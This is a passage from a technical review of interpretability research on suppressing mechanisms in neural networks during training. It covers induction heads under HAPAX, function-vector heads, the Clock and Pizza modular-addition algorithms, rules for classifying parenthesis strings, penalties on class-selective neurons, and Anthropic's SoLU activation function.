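On the standard test, HAPAX scored only 1.1 points lower overall than the ordinary model, and the entire loss came from the three sentence-level tasks. On the other 31 tasks, it averaged 20.4% against the ordinary model's 18.8%. HAPAX did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. It scored higher on capitals (42.3% against 29.6%) and past tenses (78.2% against 55.3%), but lower on capitalizing whole words (59.0% against 78.2%).

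When the examples did not contain the right answer, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Of the 28 tasks where the two models differed significantly, HAPAX did better on 26. Şahin and colleagues conclude that part of the ordinary model's standard score came from copying answers from the examples.

That is probably right, but the second test favors a model that avoids repeating labels, which is close to what HAPAX trains. In this test, the right answer may not appear in the examples. If the task is to label reviews as positive or negative and the right answer is "positive", all five examples must be labeled "negative", so learning from them favors answering "negative" again. On sentiment, the ordinary model dropped from 64.6% to 2.7%, while HAPAX rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. The results are good evidence that abstractive learning survived, but much weaker evidence that HAPAX improved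 it.

The 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results to the smaller ones. HAPAX scored 25.2% on the standard test, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model. With the answer kept out, HAPAX scored 30.3% and the ordinary model 18.4%. But accuracy was low at both sizes, especially on translation, and a task that both models nearly always fail can't show whether suppression did any harm.

### Where suppression did harm

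On the standard version of the sentence-level tasks, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 9.4%. These tasks were sentiment, the topic of a news story, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so the ordinary model's 20.4% is about what random guessing would give. It may have learned from the examples only which kinds of answer are allowed. HAPAX scored 5.2%, so it often failed to learn even that, and evidently damaged this modest part of learning from examples. At 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on the sentence-level tasks fell less, from 41.2% to 23.2%.

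HAPAX also did worse on nearly all extractive tasks, in which the answer is one of the words in the query. When asked to choose the first of three words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and HAPAX 19.1%, which is worse than picking one of the three at random. Accuracy at finding a person's name in a news sentence was 72.0% for the ordinary model and 19.9% for HAPAX.

An induction head alone would not solve such tasks. After "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the right answer is "pen", but exact induction would match the colon and copy "foil". The intervention therefore suppressed a wider range of copying than the formula suggests. That makes the preserved performance on abstractive tasks more impressive, but it also means that missing induction heads alone can't explain the losses on extractive tasks.

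The thresholded model did about half as well as the ordinary one on abstractive tasks. These tasks may need some copying, and HAPAX may have left just enough of it. Şahin and colleagues instead point out that the broad threshold also removes useful training signal unrelated to copying. On their account, translation improved because words in different languages usually have less similar embeddings, so the mask did not remove them. The thresholded model could hardly copy at all, but it scored 29.1% on capitals, close to the ordinary model's 29.6%.

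A control that masked 52.5% of tokens at random would help distinguish between these explanations, but the only reported control masked 31.7%. That control also stopped too early to show much about abstractive learning. In the runs with extra seeds, accuracy on prompts whose examples did not contain the answer stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both kinds of model, then rose in both at about the same time.

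### Heads that carry the task

If induction heads do not support the abstractive tasks, another mechanism must. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task shown by the examples, which they called a function vector. When they added this vector to the residual stream on a prompt with no examples, the model still tended to do the task. For a prompt about capitals, the vector would represent something like "give the capital", without specifying which one.

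In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) identified function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, scoring each head in three steps.

1. They averaged the head's output over prompts with correct examples of a task.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was.
3. They inserted the average output into the head while the model read the shuffled prompt, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

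The score is

S(h) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, average output inserted in h) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

averaged over prompts and tasks. If "Cairo" has a probability of 0.05 after shuffled examples and 0.25 once the head's usual output for capitals is inserted, the score for that prompt is 0.20. Unlike the prefix-matching score, it measures an effect on the answer, whatever the head attends to.

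Few heads are among the top 2% on both scores, and in seven of the 12 models none are. But function-vector heads typically have higher prefix-matching scores than at least 90% of all heads, so an experiment that ablates induction heads can remove some function-vector heads by accident. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the strongest function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters did about as little harm to learning from examples as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still did substantial harm.

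These results come from fully trained models, so induction heads could still have been needed earlier in training, and there is some reason to suspect they were. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Some heads began with high induction scores, which later fell as their function-vector scores rose, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They conjectured that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training. They also considered that these heads may do several jobs at once, and that their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied.

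### Compensation or independence

HAPAX comes close to the experiment that Yin and Steinhardt proposed. Şahin and colleagues found function-vector heads in both the HAPAX model and the ordinary one. Ablating these heads harmed performance on abstractive tasks more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Both models also developed concept heads, which are important for translation and copy the meaning of a whole word instead of a particular token.

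The HAPAX model formed the same kinds of heads as the ordinary model and gained the capability at about the same time. This favors independence. If the ordinary model had relied on induction for these tasks, we would expect the HAPAX model to learn them later or to develop something unusual in place of induction. The result also counts against a strong version of the stepping-stone conjecture, because function-vector heads formed without the usual burst of induction heads.

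A weaker version is still possible, because the HAPAX model kept some prefix matching and a future function-vector head might need only a little of it early in training. One could test this by checking how the HAPAX model's function-vector heads scored on prefix matching at earlier checkpoints. The training run was also short, at 19,900 steps. If function-vector heads emerge around step 16,000, as in Yin and Steinhardt's widely spaced checkpoints, the run covers only the beginning of their development.

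Some evidence from ordinary models suggests that abstractive tasks depend on induction, but it is inconclusive. Sabry and Belz ablated the strongest induction heads in each layer of a 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text, and its average score on 19 short tasks fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when they ablated random heads. The drop may have come partly from tasks that had the answer in the prompt, such as choosing a word from a list, and the ablated heads may have included function-vector heads.

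Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* because they intervened during training. They estimated how much each training sample contributed to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models while ignoring the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total. Induction heads formed later or more weakly, and in-context learning declined too. Ignoring random samples had no such effect. They present this as causal evidence that in-context learning depends on induction heads.

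Both results may be right, since Yin and Steinhardt found that induction and function-vector heads mattered about equally in their smallest model (70 million parameters). But the influential samples were often highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. Such text could teach a model to use its context in several ways. If so, removing it would weaken in-context learning and induction heads separately.

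The delay also didn't last, and models trained with and without the influential samples eventually reached similar prefix-matching scores, presumably because the remaining text still rewarded copying. Chen, Luo and Pan also saw some heads strengthen as others weakened in the 160-million-parameter model, which they call compensatory behavior. This resembles the induction mechanism itself relocating. HAPAX tries to prevent such relocation by masking exact repetitions throughout the training text.

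The best evidence for some compensation in the HAPAX experiment comes from previous-token heads, which perform the first step of induction. Ablating the top two brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero. The same ablation did less harm to the HAPAX model, and even less to the thresholded model. Şahin and colleagues infer that training without the copying reward produced more distributed ways of learning from the prompt.

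If so, the capability survived but its mechanism changed. Previous-token heads have uses besides induction, such as joining the pieces of a word, and a model probably also has to track which answer followed which example. The ordinary model may do all this with a few strong heads that developed partly for copying. Training gave the HAPAX model less reward for forming such heads, so it could have spread the same work over more heads, which would be relocation, or learned another way to connect examples with answers.

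The ablation can't distinguish these possibilities. It also removes the same number of heads from each network, although the networks may have different numbers of them, and the thresholded model was less accurate before the ablation, so its accuracy had less room to fall. The abstractive tasks seem largely independent of strong induction heads, but some of the earlier steps they share with induction may have been rearranged.

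### Preventing the induction circuit in a much smaller model

HAPAX uses a simple rule to decide which tokens reward copying. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead identified them from measurements on a trained model. They used a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. (They also used the method to influence which of two algorithms a network learns for classifying strings of parentheses.)

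For each token and each head, they estimated a susceptibility, which measures how the head would respond if that token counted slightly more in training:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The covariance is over random variations of the weights around their trained values. L is the average loss, ℓ is the loss on the token in question, and φ is the rise in the average loss when only that head's weights vary. Each token gets 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and Murfet combined them into a single value z using the second principal component, the weighted sum that captures the second-largest pattern of variation. Tokens that complete a repeated pair tend to have a strongly negative z.

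They then trained new models in which each token's loss had a weight. To suppress induction, they set

weight = 0 if z < −2, 1 + z/2 if z is between −2 and 0, and 1 if z > 0

A token with z = −1 counted half as much as usual. Other runs kept all weights at 1, or raised the weight of the strongly negative tokens to 2 or 4. Each condition had four seeds.

Setting the weight to zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, as measured by the prefix-matching score, and previous-token heads were also weaker. Increasing the weight had the opposite effect, and models with a weight of 4 often developed three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Training can therefore encourage or suppress induction heads without any penalty on attention, although in this case the measurements took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

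The intervention affected more than copying. The suppressed model also responded differently to word endings, parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. Its loss on ordinary text was the highest of the four conditions and began to diverge from the normal model's at about the time the induction circuit usually forms. So whatever else the network learned did not fully make up for the missing circuit.

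That is a weak test of whether the network could have compensated, because once the repeated tokens no longer counted, training did not reward finding another way to predict them. HAPAX has the same limitation for copying, but its tests of other in-context tasks show what the network could still learn. Wang and Murfet measured head scores, susceptibilities and loss, but did not test the model on tasks with examples in the prompt or look for a replacement mechanism. Their experiment shows that changing the training signal can keep an induction circuit from forming, but not which capabilities would survive without it.

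## Modular addition and other tasks with more than one solution

It is hard to work out how a language model keeps a capability after suppression, because nobody can list all the ways of predicting text. For some arithmetic tasks, researchers can write down two complete solutions and check which one a network has learned. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this for modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by p. On a clock, p is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

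Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo p = 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Some networks had ordinary trainable attention. In others, attention always gave both numbers the same weight. A trainable head can multiply two inputs, because it multiplies an attention weight that depends on the tokens by a value that also depends on them. Uniform attention removes this way of multiplying, so it is a form of suppression by architecture. Networks of both kinds still reached 100% accuracy on the pairs left out of training. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two kinds usually do so with different algorithms, which they call Clock and Pizza.

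### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle by giving each number a the vector

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

Here k is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle. If k is 1, they are in their usual order. A network typically uses several circles, each with a different k.

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and others had already described in networks with trainable attention, adds the two angles:

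cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Every term multiplies something about a by something about b. The network then compares the result with each possible answer c:

logit(c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

This is largest when c is the correct answer.

The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two vectors, which uniform attention makes easy. The average is

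½[E(a) + E(b)] = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The average of the points for a and b lies inside the circle, on a line through the center at half the angle of a+b. Its distance from the center depends on a−b. On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The sums 1+3 and 10+6 both give 4, but the average for 1+3 lies at 60 degrees, 0.87 from the center, while the average for 10+6 lies at 240 degrees, 0.5 from the center. Both averages are on the same line, on opposite sides of the center.

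The network therefore has to treat opposite points alike and double the angle. Absolute values do both, because they ignore the sign and because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides always have the same sign and differ by a factor of at most 1.41. An MLP can easily compute absolute values. Setting t to w(a+b)/2 gives the cosine of the full angle, and a similar formula gives the sine. The logit is then

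logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c)

This is the Clock logit multiplied by a factor that shrinks as a and b move toward opposite sides of the circle.

Averaging the two positions can fail, as it does for 3+9. On the clock, 3 is at (0, 1) and 9 is at (0, −1), so their average is (0, 0) and every logit is zero. The positions of 2 and 8 also average to (0, 0), so the average can't be used to tell 2+8 = 10 from 3+9 = 12. The Clock algorithm gets 3+9 right because its formulas give a cosine of 1 and a sine of 0, which is the position of 12.

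With an odd p, no two numbers are exactly opposite. The factor is zero only if πk(a−b)/p is an odd multiple of π/2, which requires

2k(a−b) = p × (an odd number)

The left side is even, and the right side is odd if p is odd, so they can't be equal. But the factor can come close to zero. With p = 59, it is only 0.027 for the worst pairs on each circle.

Different circles have different weak pairs, so using several makes up for much of this. Zhong and colleagues also found companion circles on which the angles are doubled. There, 3 and 9 would land on the same point, and the companion's logit,

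−cos w(a−b) × cos w(a+b−c)

would have its full strength. A companion circle can't replace the original one, because its logit has the wrong sign when a and b are close together. In the trained network, the companions hardly mattered, and accuracy without them was still 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they form early to cover the weak pairs and that training later prunes them.

### Telling the two apart

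Both algorithms give the right answers, so accuracy on the full task can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues used two other measures. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. It is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. Pizza uses only the sum of the vectors, so the gradients should be identical and the measure should be 1. In Clock, the gradient for each number depends on the other number, so the two generally differ.

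The second measure, distance irrelevance, tests for Pizza's extra factor. If L is the logit of the correct answer, then

distance irrelevance = (average spread of L among pairs with the same a−b) / (spread of L among all pairs)

where the spread is the standard deviation. A low value means that a−b largely determines how strongly the network favors the correct answer, as Pizza predicts.

| Example network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
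|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Trainable attention | 0.33 | 0.85 |

When the uniform-attention network's input was reduced to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The formulas share their main term, so even the wrong one fits fairly well, and a good fit alone is weak evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm. Failures on particular inputs are stronger evidence. With a single circle, this network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a−b. The accuracy of the network with trainable attention did not depend on a−b.

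### Between uniform and trainable attention

To study intermediate cases, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

new attention = α × (trainable attention) + (1 − α) × (uniform attention)

In networks of a fixed width, low values of α mostly gave Pizza and high values mostly gave Clock, with a fairly clear transition between them. The transition came at a higher α in wider networks. "The Clock and the Pizza" attributes this to linear layers gaining more from extra width than attention does. Some networks near the transition may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

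Networks with trainable attention do not always learn Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that, after several attempts, training produced a much wider network with fully trainable attention that scored 0.995 on gradient symmetricity and 0.156 on distance irrelevance, which makes it a Pizza network by the paper's criteria. In one network that ended up with Clock, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. If that is typical, uniform attention may mainly keep a network on a solution it would otherwise leave behind, rather than push it toward an unusual one.

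Clock and Pizza also describe only some of the networks. Among the one-layer transformers that solved the task, 34% arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later work.

### Whether Clock and Pizza are different mechanisms

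McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more general algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91, because only one number from 0 to 90 has both remainders.

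A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use, but a network can still use circles to narrow down the candidates approximately. Suppose the answer is 10. On a circle with k = 17, neighboring numbers differ by 7, so 3 and 17 get almost as high a logit as 10. On a circle with k = 3, both are far from 10 and get negative logits. Adding the Clock logits from the two circles gives 2 for 10 and about 0.38 each for 3 and 17. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and they observed such growth with both kinds of attention.

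This is compatible with two different mechanisms. McCracken and colleagues compare their general algorithm to a textbook search method that programmers can implement in several ways, and they accept that the underlying circuits may be very different. They show that the networks share a strategy, but they don't establish whether a given network multiplies or averages.

A later paper by some of the same researchers goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with trainable attention average too, and that Clock does not arise naturally in practice. They approximate the input to each neuron in the MLP by

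cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If φ and φ′ are equal, this depends only on the sum of the two vectors, which is what Pizza uses. If they differ, a group of such neurons also contains information about a and b separately. In hundreds of trained networks, φ and φ′ were usually nearly equal with either kind of attention. The researchers also examined the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of Clock. For neurons tuned to the same circle, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the disc that averaging would produce.

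This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network have similar inputs to their neurons, but weaker evidence that they compute the answer in the same way. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity, the distance between the two kinds of network was 0.77, where zero means identical distributions. The largest distance between any two of their four architectures was 1.35. They call the difference small in the text but label it very strong in a table. They also report that with trainable attention, some neurons respond partly to a+b itself, which requires some of the multiplication used in Clock. The remaining 1% of the variance could also matter, because the disc carries almost no signal for pairs on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

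So whether the two networks count as the same depends on what one compares.

| What is compared | Trainable and uniform attention |
|---|---|
| Answers | Same |
| Overall strategy | Same, with several circles that together single out the answer |
| Inputs to the MLP neurons | Very similar |
| Response to small changes in each number's vector | Often different |

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two models as equivalent only relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because a definition without one has absurd consequences. It also treats similarity as a matter of degree. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built transformers to run them. Four of the programs sort the list, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They scored how interchangeable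 the transformers' internal representations were on a scale from 0 to 1. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs.

An unsuitable description can also make similar computations look different. Earlier work had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, while those trained on addition used only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the way researchers had ordered the numbers. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of a single base, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so multiplication is another case of modular addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

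Networks that share an algorithm can still differ in ways that matter for suppression. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and changed only how strongly the training signal reached each neuron. Networks trained the usual way used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer, while equalizing the signal across neurons raised this to 254. Both kinds of network used the same periodic computation, but those that spread it across more neurons were more robust to the deletion of neurons. The more concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast afterward, largely by recruiting neurons that they had hardly used.

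Researchers have not settled on one view of Clock and Pizza. Sager and colleagues still treat Pizza as a separate algorithm, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard transformer as using Clock. For a suppression experiment, it is most useful to compare networks at the level where the intervention acts. Uniform attention prevents heads from multiplying their inputs, so the interpretation depends on whether the ordinary network needed that multiplication. If it did, the network with uniform attention compensated with an alternative mechanism, unlike the induction heads that relocated. If the ordinary network was mostly averaging anyway, the case is closer to independence. Evidence from gradients supports the first reading, while evidence from geometry supports the second, so the standard example of two algorithms for one task is less clear-cut than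 it first seemed.

### Two rules for parentheses

It is easier to tell two solutions apart if they disagree on some inputs. Wang and Murfet studied such a case with a task from Li and others, in which a transformer labels strings of up to 40 parentheses as correct or incorrect. Two rules fit all the training data:

- Nested accepts a string if it has equally many opening and closing parentheses and, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones.
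- Equal-Count accepts any string with equally many of each.

The Nested and Equal-Count rules both accept "(())" and reject "((()", but only Equal-Count accepts "))((". The training set leaves out every string that only Equal-Count accepts, so a network can label it perfectly with either rule. Wang and Murfet test the network on the excluded strings, where a network using Nested would score 1 and one using Equal-Count would score 0.

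They wanted to control which rule a network learns by changing only the mix of training strings. Their method relies on the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. A low λ means that the weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss much. For two solutions A and B that fit n training examples equally well, Bayesian theory gives odds in favor of A of roughly

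n^(λ_B − λ_A)

so a small difference in λ can be decisive. Applying this to neural networks assumes that ordinary training behaves somewhat like Bayesian inference, which is still a hypothesis.

Wang and Murfet estimated how each training string affects λ for networks that had learned each rule, and two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as "()))", would be correct without the last two closing parentheses. "Almost equal" strings, such as "))()", have two more of one parenthesis than the other, and closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for much of the string. All of these strings are incorrect under both rules, so adding them gives no evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet replaced some of the incorrect strings in the training set with one kind or the other and trained 100 networks on each version.

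| Training set | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Adding more "almost nested" strings to the training set raised λ for Nested, as intended, and left it nearly unchanged for Equal-Count. All 100 networks then learned Equal-Count. The intervention suppressed Nested without penalizing it or removing any part of the network, and a test on strings like those in the training set would not have revealed the change.

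The other intervention had a weaker effect. Wang and Murfet chose the "almost equal" strings to raise λ for Equal-Count, but λ fell for both rules, and it fell more for Nested. This still favored Nested, but not in the way the theory had predicted. They suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may break down for changes this large. They also removed about two thirds of the original incorrect strings from this training set, which may explain part of the effect.

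The names of the rules describe how the networks behave, and Wang and Murfet did not trace the computation inside them. Even their three clearest examples of Nested scored only about 0.91 on the excluded strings, so these networks had learned only an approximation of the rule. Two networks that both follow Equal-Count could also count in different ways, which could raise the same dispute as with Clock and Pizza over whether they share a mechanism.

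## Changing what single neurons respond to

Researchers have also tried to suppress structure much smaller than an algorithm by changing what single neurons respond to. Some trained image classifiers whose neurons were not supposed to prefer one class of image, while others pursued the opposite aim and designed language models meant to keep each neuron to a single concept. Both had to work out whether the property they suppressed had disappeared or had only moved somewhere their measure did not cover.

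### Neurons that prefer one class

Many neurons in an image classifier respond more strongly to one class of image than to the rest. Since other neurons may cover for an ablated one, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, suppressed the preference during training instead. They used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and treated the average output of each filter as one neuron. Each neuron gets the score

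selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation on the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The score is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. A neuron can score low and still carry information about many classes.

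They then trained on

L = classification loss − α × (average selectivity)

taking the average within each layer first and then across layers. A negative α suppresses selectivity and a positive α promotes it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective. For each strength they trained 20 networks with different seeds: ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR10, which has 10.

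| Network | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6-fold | +2.0 |
| ResNet18 | 3-fold | None detectable |
| ResNet20 | 2.5-fold | None detectable |
| ResNet20 | About 20-fold | −2 |
| VGG16 | 5-fold | −0.5 |
| VGG16 | 10-fold | About −1 |

ResNet18 was most accurate at α = −1, where its selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy dropped below 51.6% only once selectivity was down to about 0.10. Selectivity itself may not be bad for a network, because many kinds of penalty help when a network can memorize its data, and Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class.

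Promoting selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, α = 0.1. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy had fallen to about 25%. In ResNet20, promotion also left many neurons permanently inactive. This does not fully explain the loss of accuracy, because accuracy still collapsed when Leavitt and Morcos switched to a type of neuron that cannot become permanently inactive.

So these networks can classify images almost as well with very little selectivity in single neurons. Whether they compensated for its loss is less clear. At some settings, ResNet18 needed up to 51 epochs instead of 35 to come within 5% of its best accuracy. This could be because it had to learn a less convenient solution, but a penalty can also slow training without removing anything the network needs.

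### Searching combinations of neurons

A network could also have kept its selectivity in combinations of neurons, which the score doesn't measure. Suppose one neuron responds with 1 to cats and 0.8 to dogs, and another responds with 0.8 to cats and 1 to dogs. Each has a selectivity of 0.11. But the first neuron's response minus 0.8 times the second's is 0.36 for cats and 0 for dogs. This difference is perfectly selective, and the next layer can compute it with ordinary weights.

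Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. The first was canonical correlation analysis, which compares two networks by finding weighted sums of neurons in one that match weighted sums in the other. It ignores any difference that a linear remixing of the neurons could undo. If suppression had only remixed the neurons, a suppressed network should be about as close to an ordinary one as to another suppressed network. It was significantly farther from the ordinary one at every suppression strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18. This shows that the networks' internal activity changed by more than a linear remixing, but not that the change was a loss of selectivity.

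In the second check, the researchers searched each layer for the full set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity, where each direction is a weighted sum of neurons. The best directions were always more selective than the neurons themselves, as expected from a search for selectivity. But their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so most of the missing selectivity had not moved into combinations of neurons. A few highly selective directions could still have survived, since the result is an average over the whole set.

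In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best directions were almost as selective with a strong penalty as with none. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output weakens the penalty's effect. This makes sense because the output layer of a ResNet computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the neurons just before it, so if the network classifies well, some combinations of those neurons must distinguish the classes. The penalty could make individual neurons less selective, but it could not remove the selective combinations without ruining the classifier.

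### Suppression in the first epoch

Selective neurons might still help a network learn. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch in all four of the network's modules, or groups of layers. It stayed high in the last module but fell within a few epochs in the first three, so they applied the penalty only to those three. They set α to −20 and varied when the penalty was active during training.

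| When the penalty was on | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| From the start | Clearly worse, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Similar |
| For the first four epochs only | Worse at first, but recovered by epoch 20 |

They concluded that selective neurons are essential during a critical period early in training and are only a remnant of that period afterwards. Ablations partly supported this. Removing the most selective neurons did more harm in the early epochs than later, although one of the three modules did not show this clearly. But in these modules, removing random neurons did more harm than removing selective ones at every stage, so the network did not depend most on the selective neurons even early in training.

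The last row of the table is also evidence against a strict critical period. A network that missed the early burst of selectivity still reached normal accuracy after the penalty was lifted. Suppression did lasting damage only when it began at the start of training and continued. Perhaps the network has to go through a selective phase at some point, and lifting the penalty let it do so late. Measuring selectivity after the penalty is lifted would help test this.

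Alternatively, the penalty may have overwhelmed the untrained network. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of about 6.9, and with α at −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6. Early in training, the loss would then have depended about as much on selectivity as on recognizing images. After an epoch of ordinary training, the network already has useful features and may be able to make them less selective without losing them. With α at −1, suppression from the start made little difference. Strongly promoting selectivity for the first four epochs also did considerable harm. Ranadive and colleagues take this as a sign that networks learn roughly the right amount of selectivity, but the same harm would be expected if any large extra term disrupts the start of training. Testing an equally large penalty on an unrelated property would help to separate the two explanations.

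Timing had a different effect in BERT. Briefly suppressing syntactic attention early in training did no harm, and the worst time to lift the penalty came later. The first steps of training are therefore probably not always the most sensitive.

### An activation function against mixed neurons

In language models, by contrast, many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret. A popular explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each one as a pattern spread over many neurons. The patterns overlap but seldom interfere, because few concepts are active at once.

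Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, a project at the AI company Anthropic, tried to suppress this mixing through the architecture. Each MLP neuron passes its input through an activation function, which normally acts on every neuron separately. They replaced it with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) give outputs of about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a concept with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged. Inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1) give outputs of 0.25 each, so a concept spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size.

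The neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the performance loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm step after the new function, which subtracts the average of the layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. With this step, models from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

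To see whether the neurons were still easier to interpret, evaluators from the team spent a minute or two on each, reading passages that activated it strongly without knowing which model it came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the change raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 42% instead of 33%, a difference that could easily be chance with 60 neurons from each model. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the usual activation function scored about halfway between the original and changed models, so competition between neurons accounts for only part of the improvement.

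### What the added step let through

LayerNorm rescales its input to a standard size, so it enlarges whatever the new function has shrunk. The following example compares a signal in one neuron with a signal spread over four.

| Input | After SoLU | After SoLU and LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

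Before normalization, the largest value in the concentrated signal is almost nine times the largest value in the spread-out one. Afterward it is less than twice as large. In fact, the division by Σ exp(xⱼ) has no effect on what the model computes, because

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x × exp(x))

The new function still favors large inputs over small ones in the same layer. But much of the apparent suppression exists only in the values before LayerNorm, which are what the evaluators saw.

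Elhage and colleagues found signs that the models made use of this. One neuron responded to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted this description. When the neuron was only weakly active, unrelated passages were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal, unblinded and limited to this neuron, though the researchers had a similar impression of others. They concluded that the architecture may make some concepts easier to see while hiding others in small activations.

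They also later became more pessimistic about their measure. Strong activations show only whether a neuron responds to a single feature when it is strongly active. A design that encourages this can leave the weak activations as mixed as before.

### How mixed are ordinary neurons?

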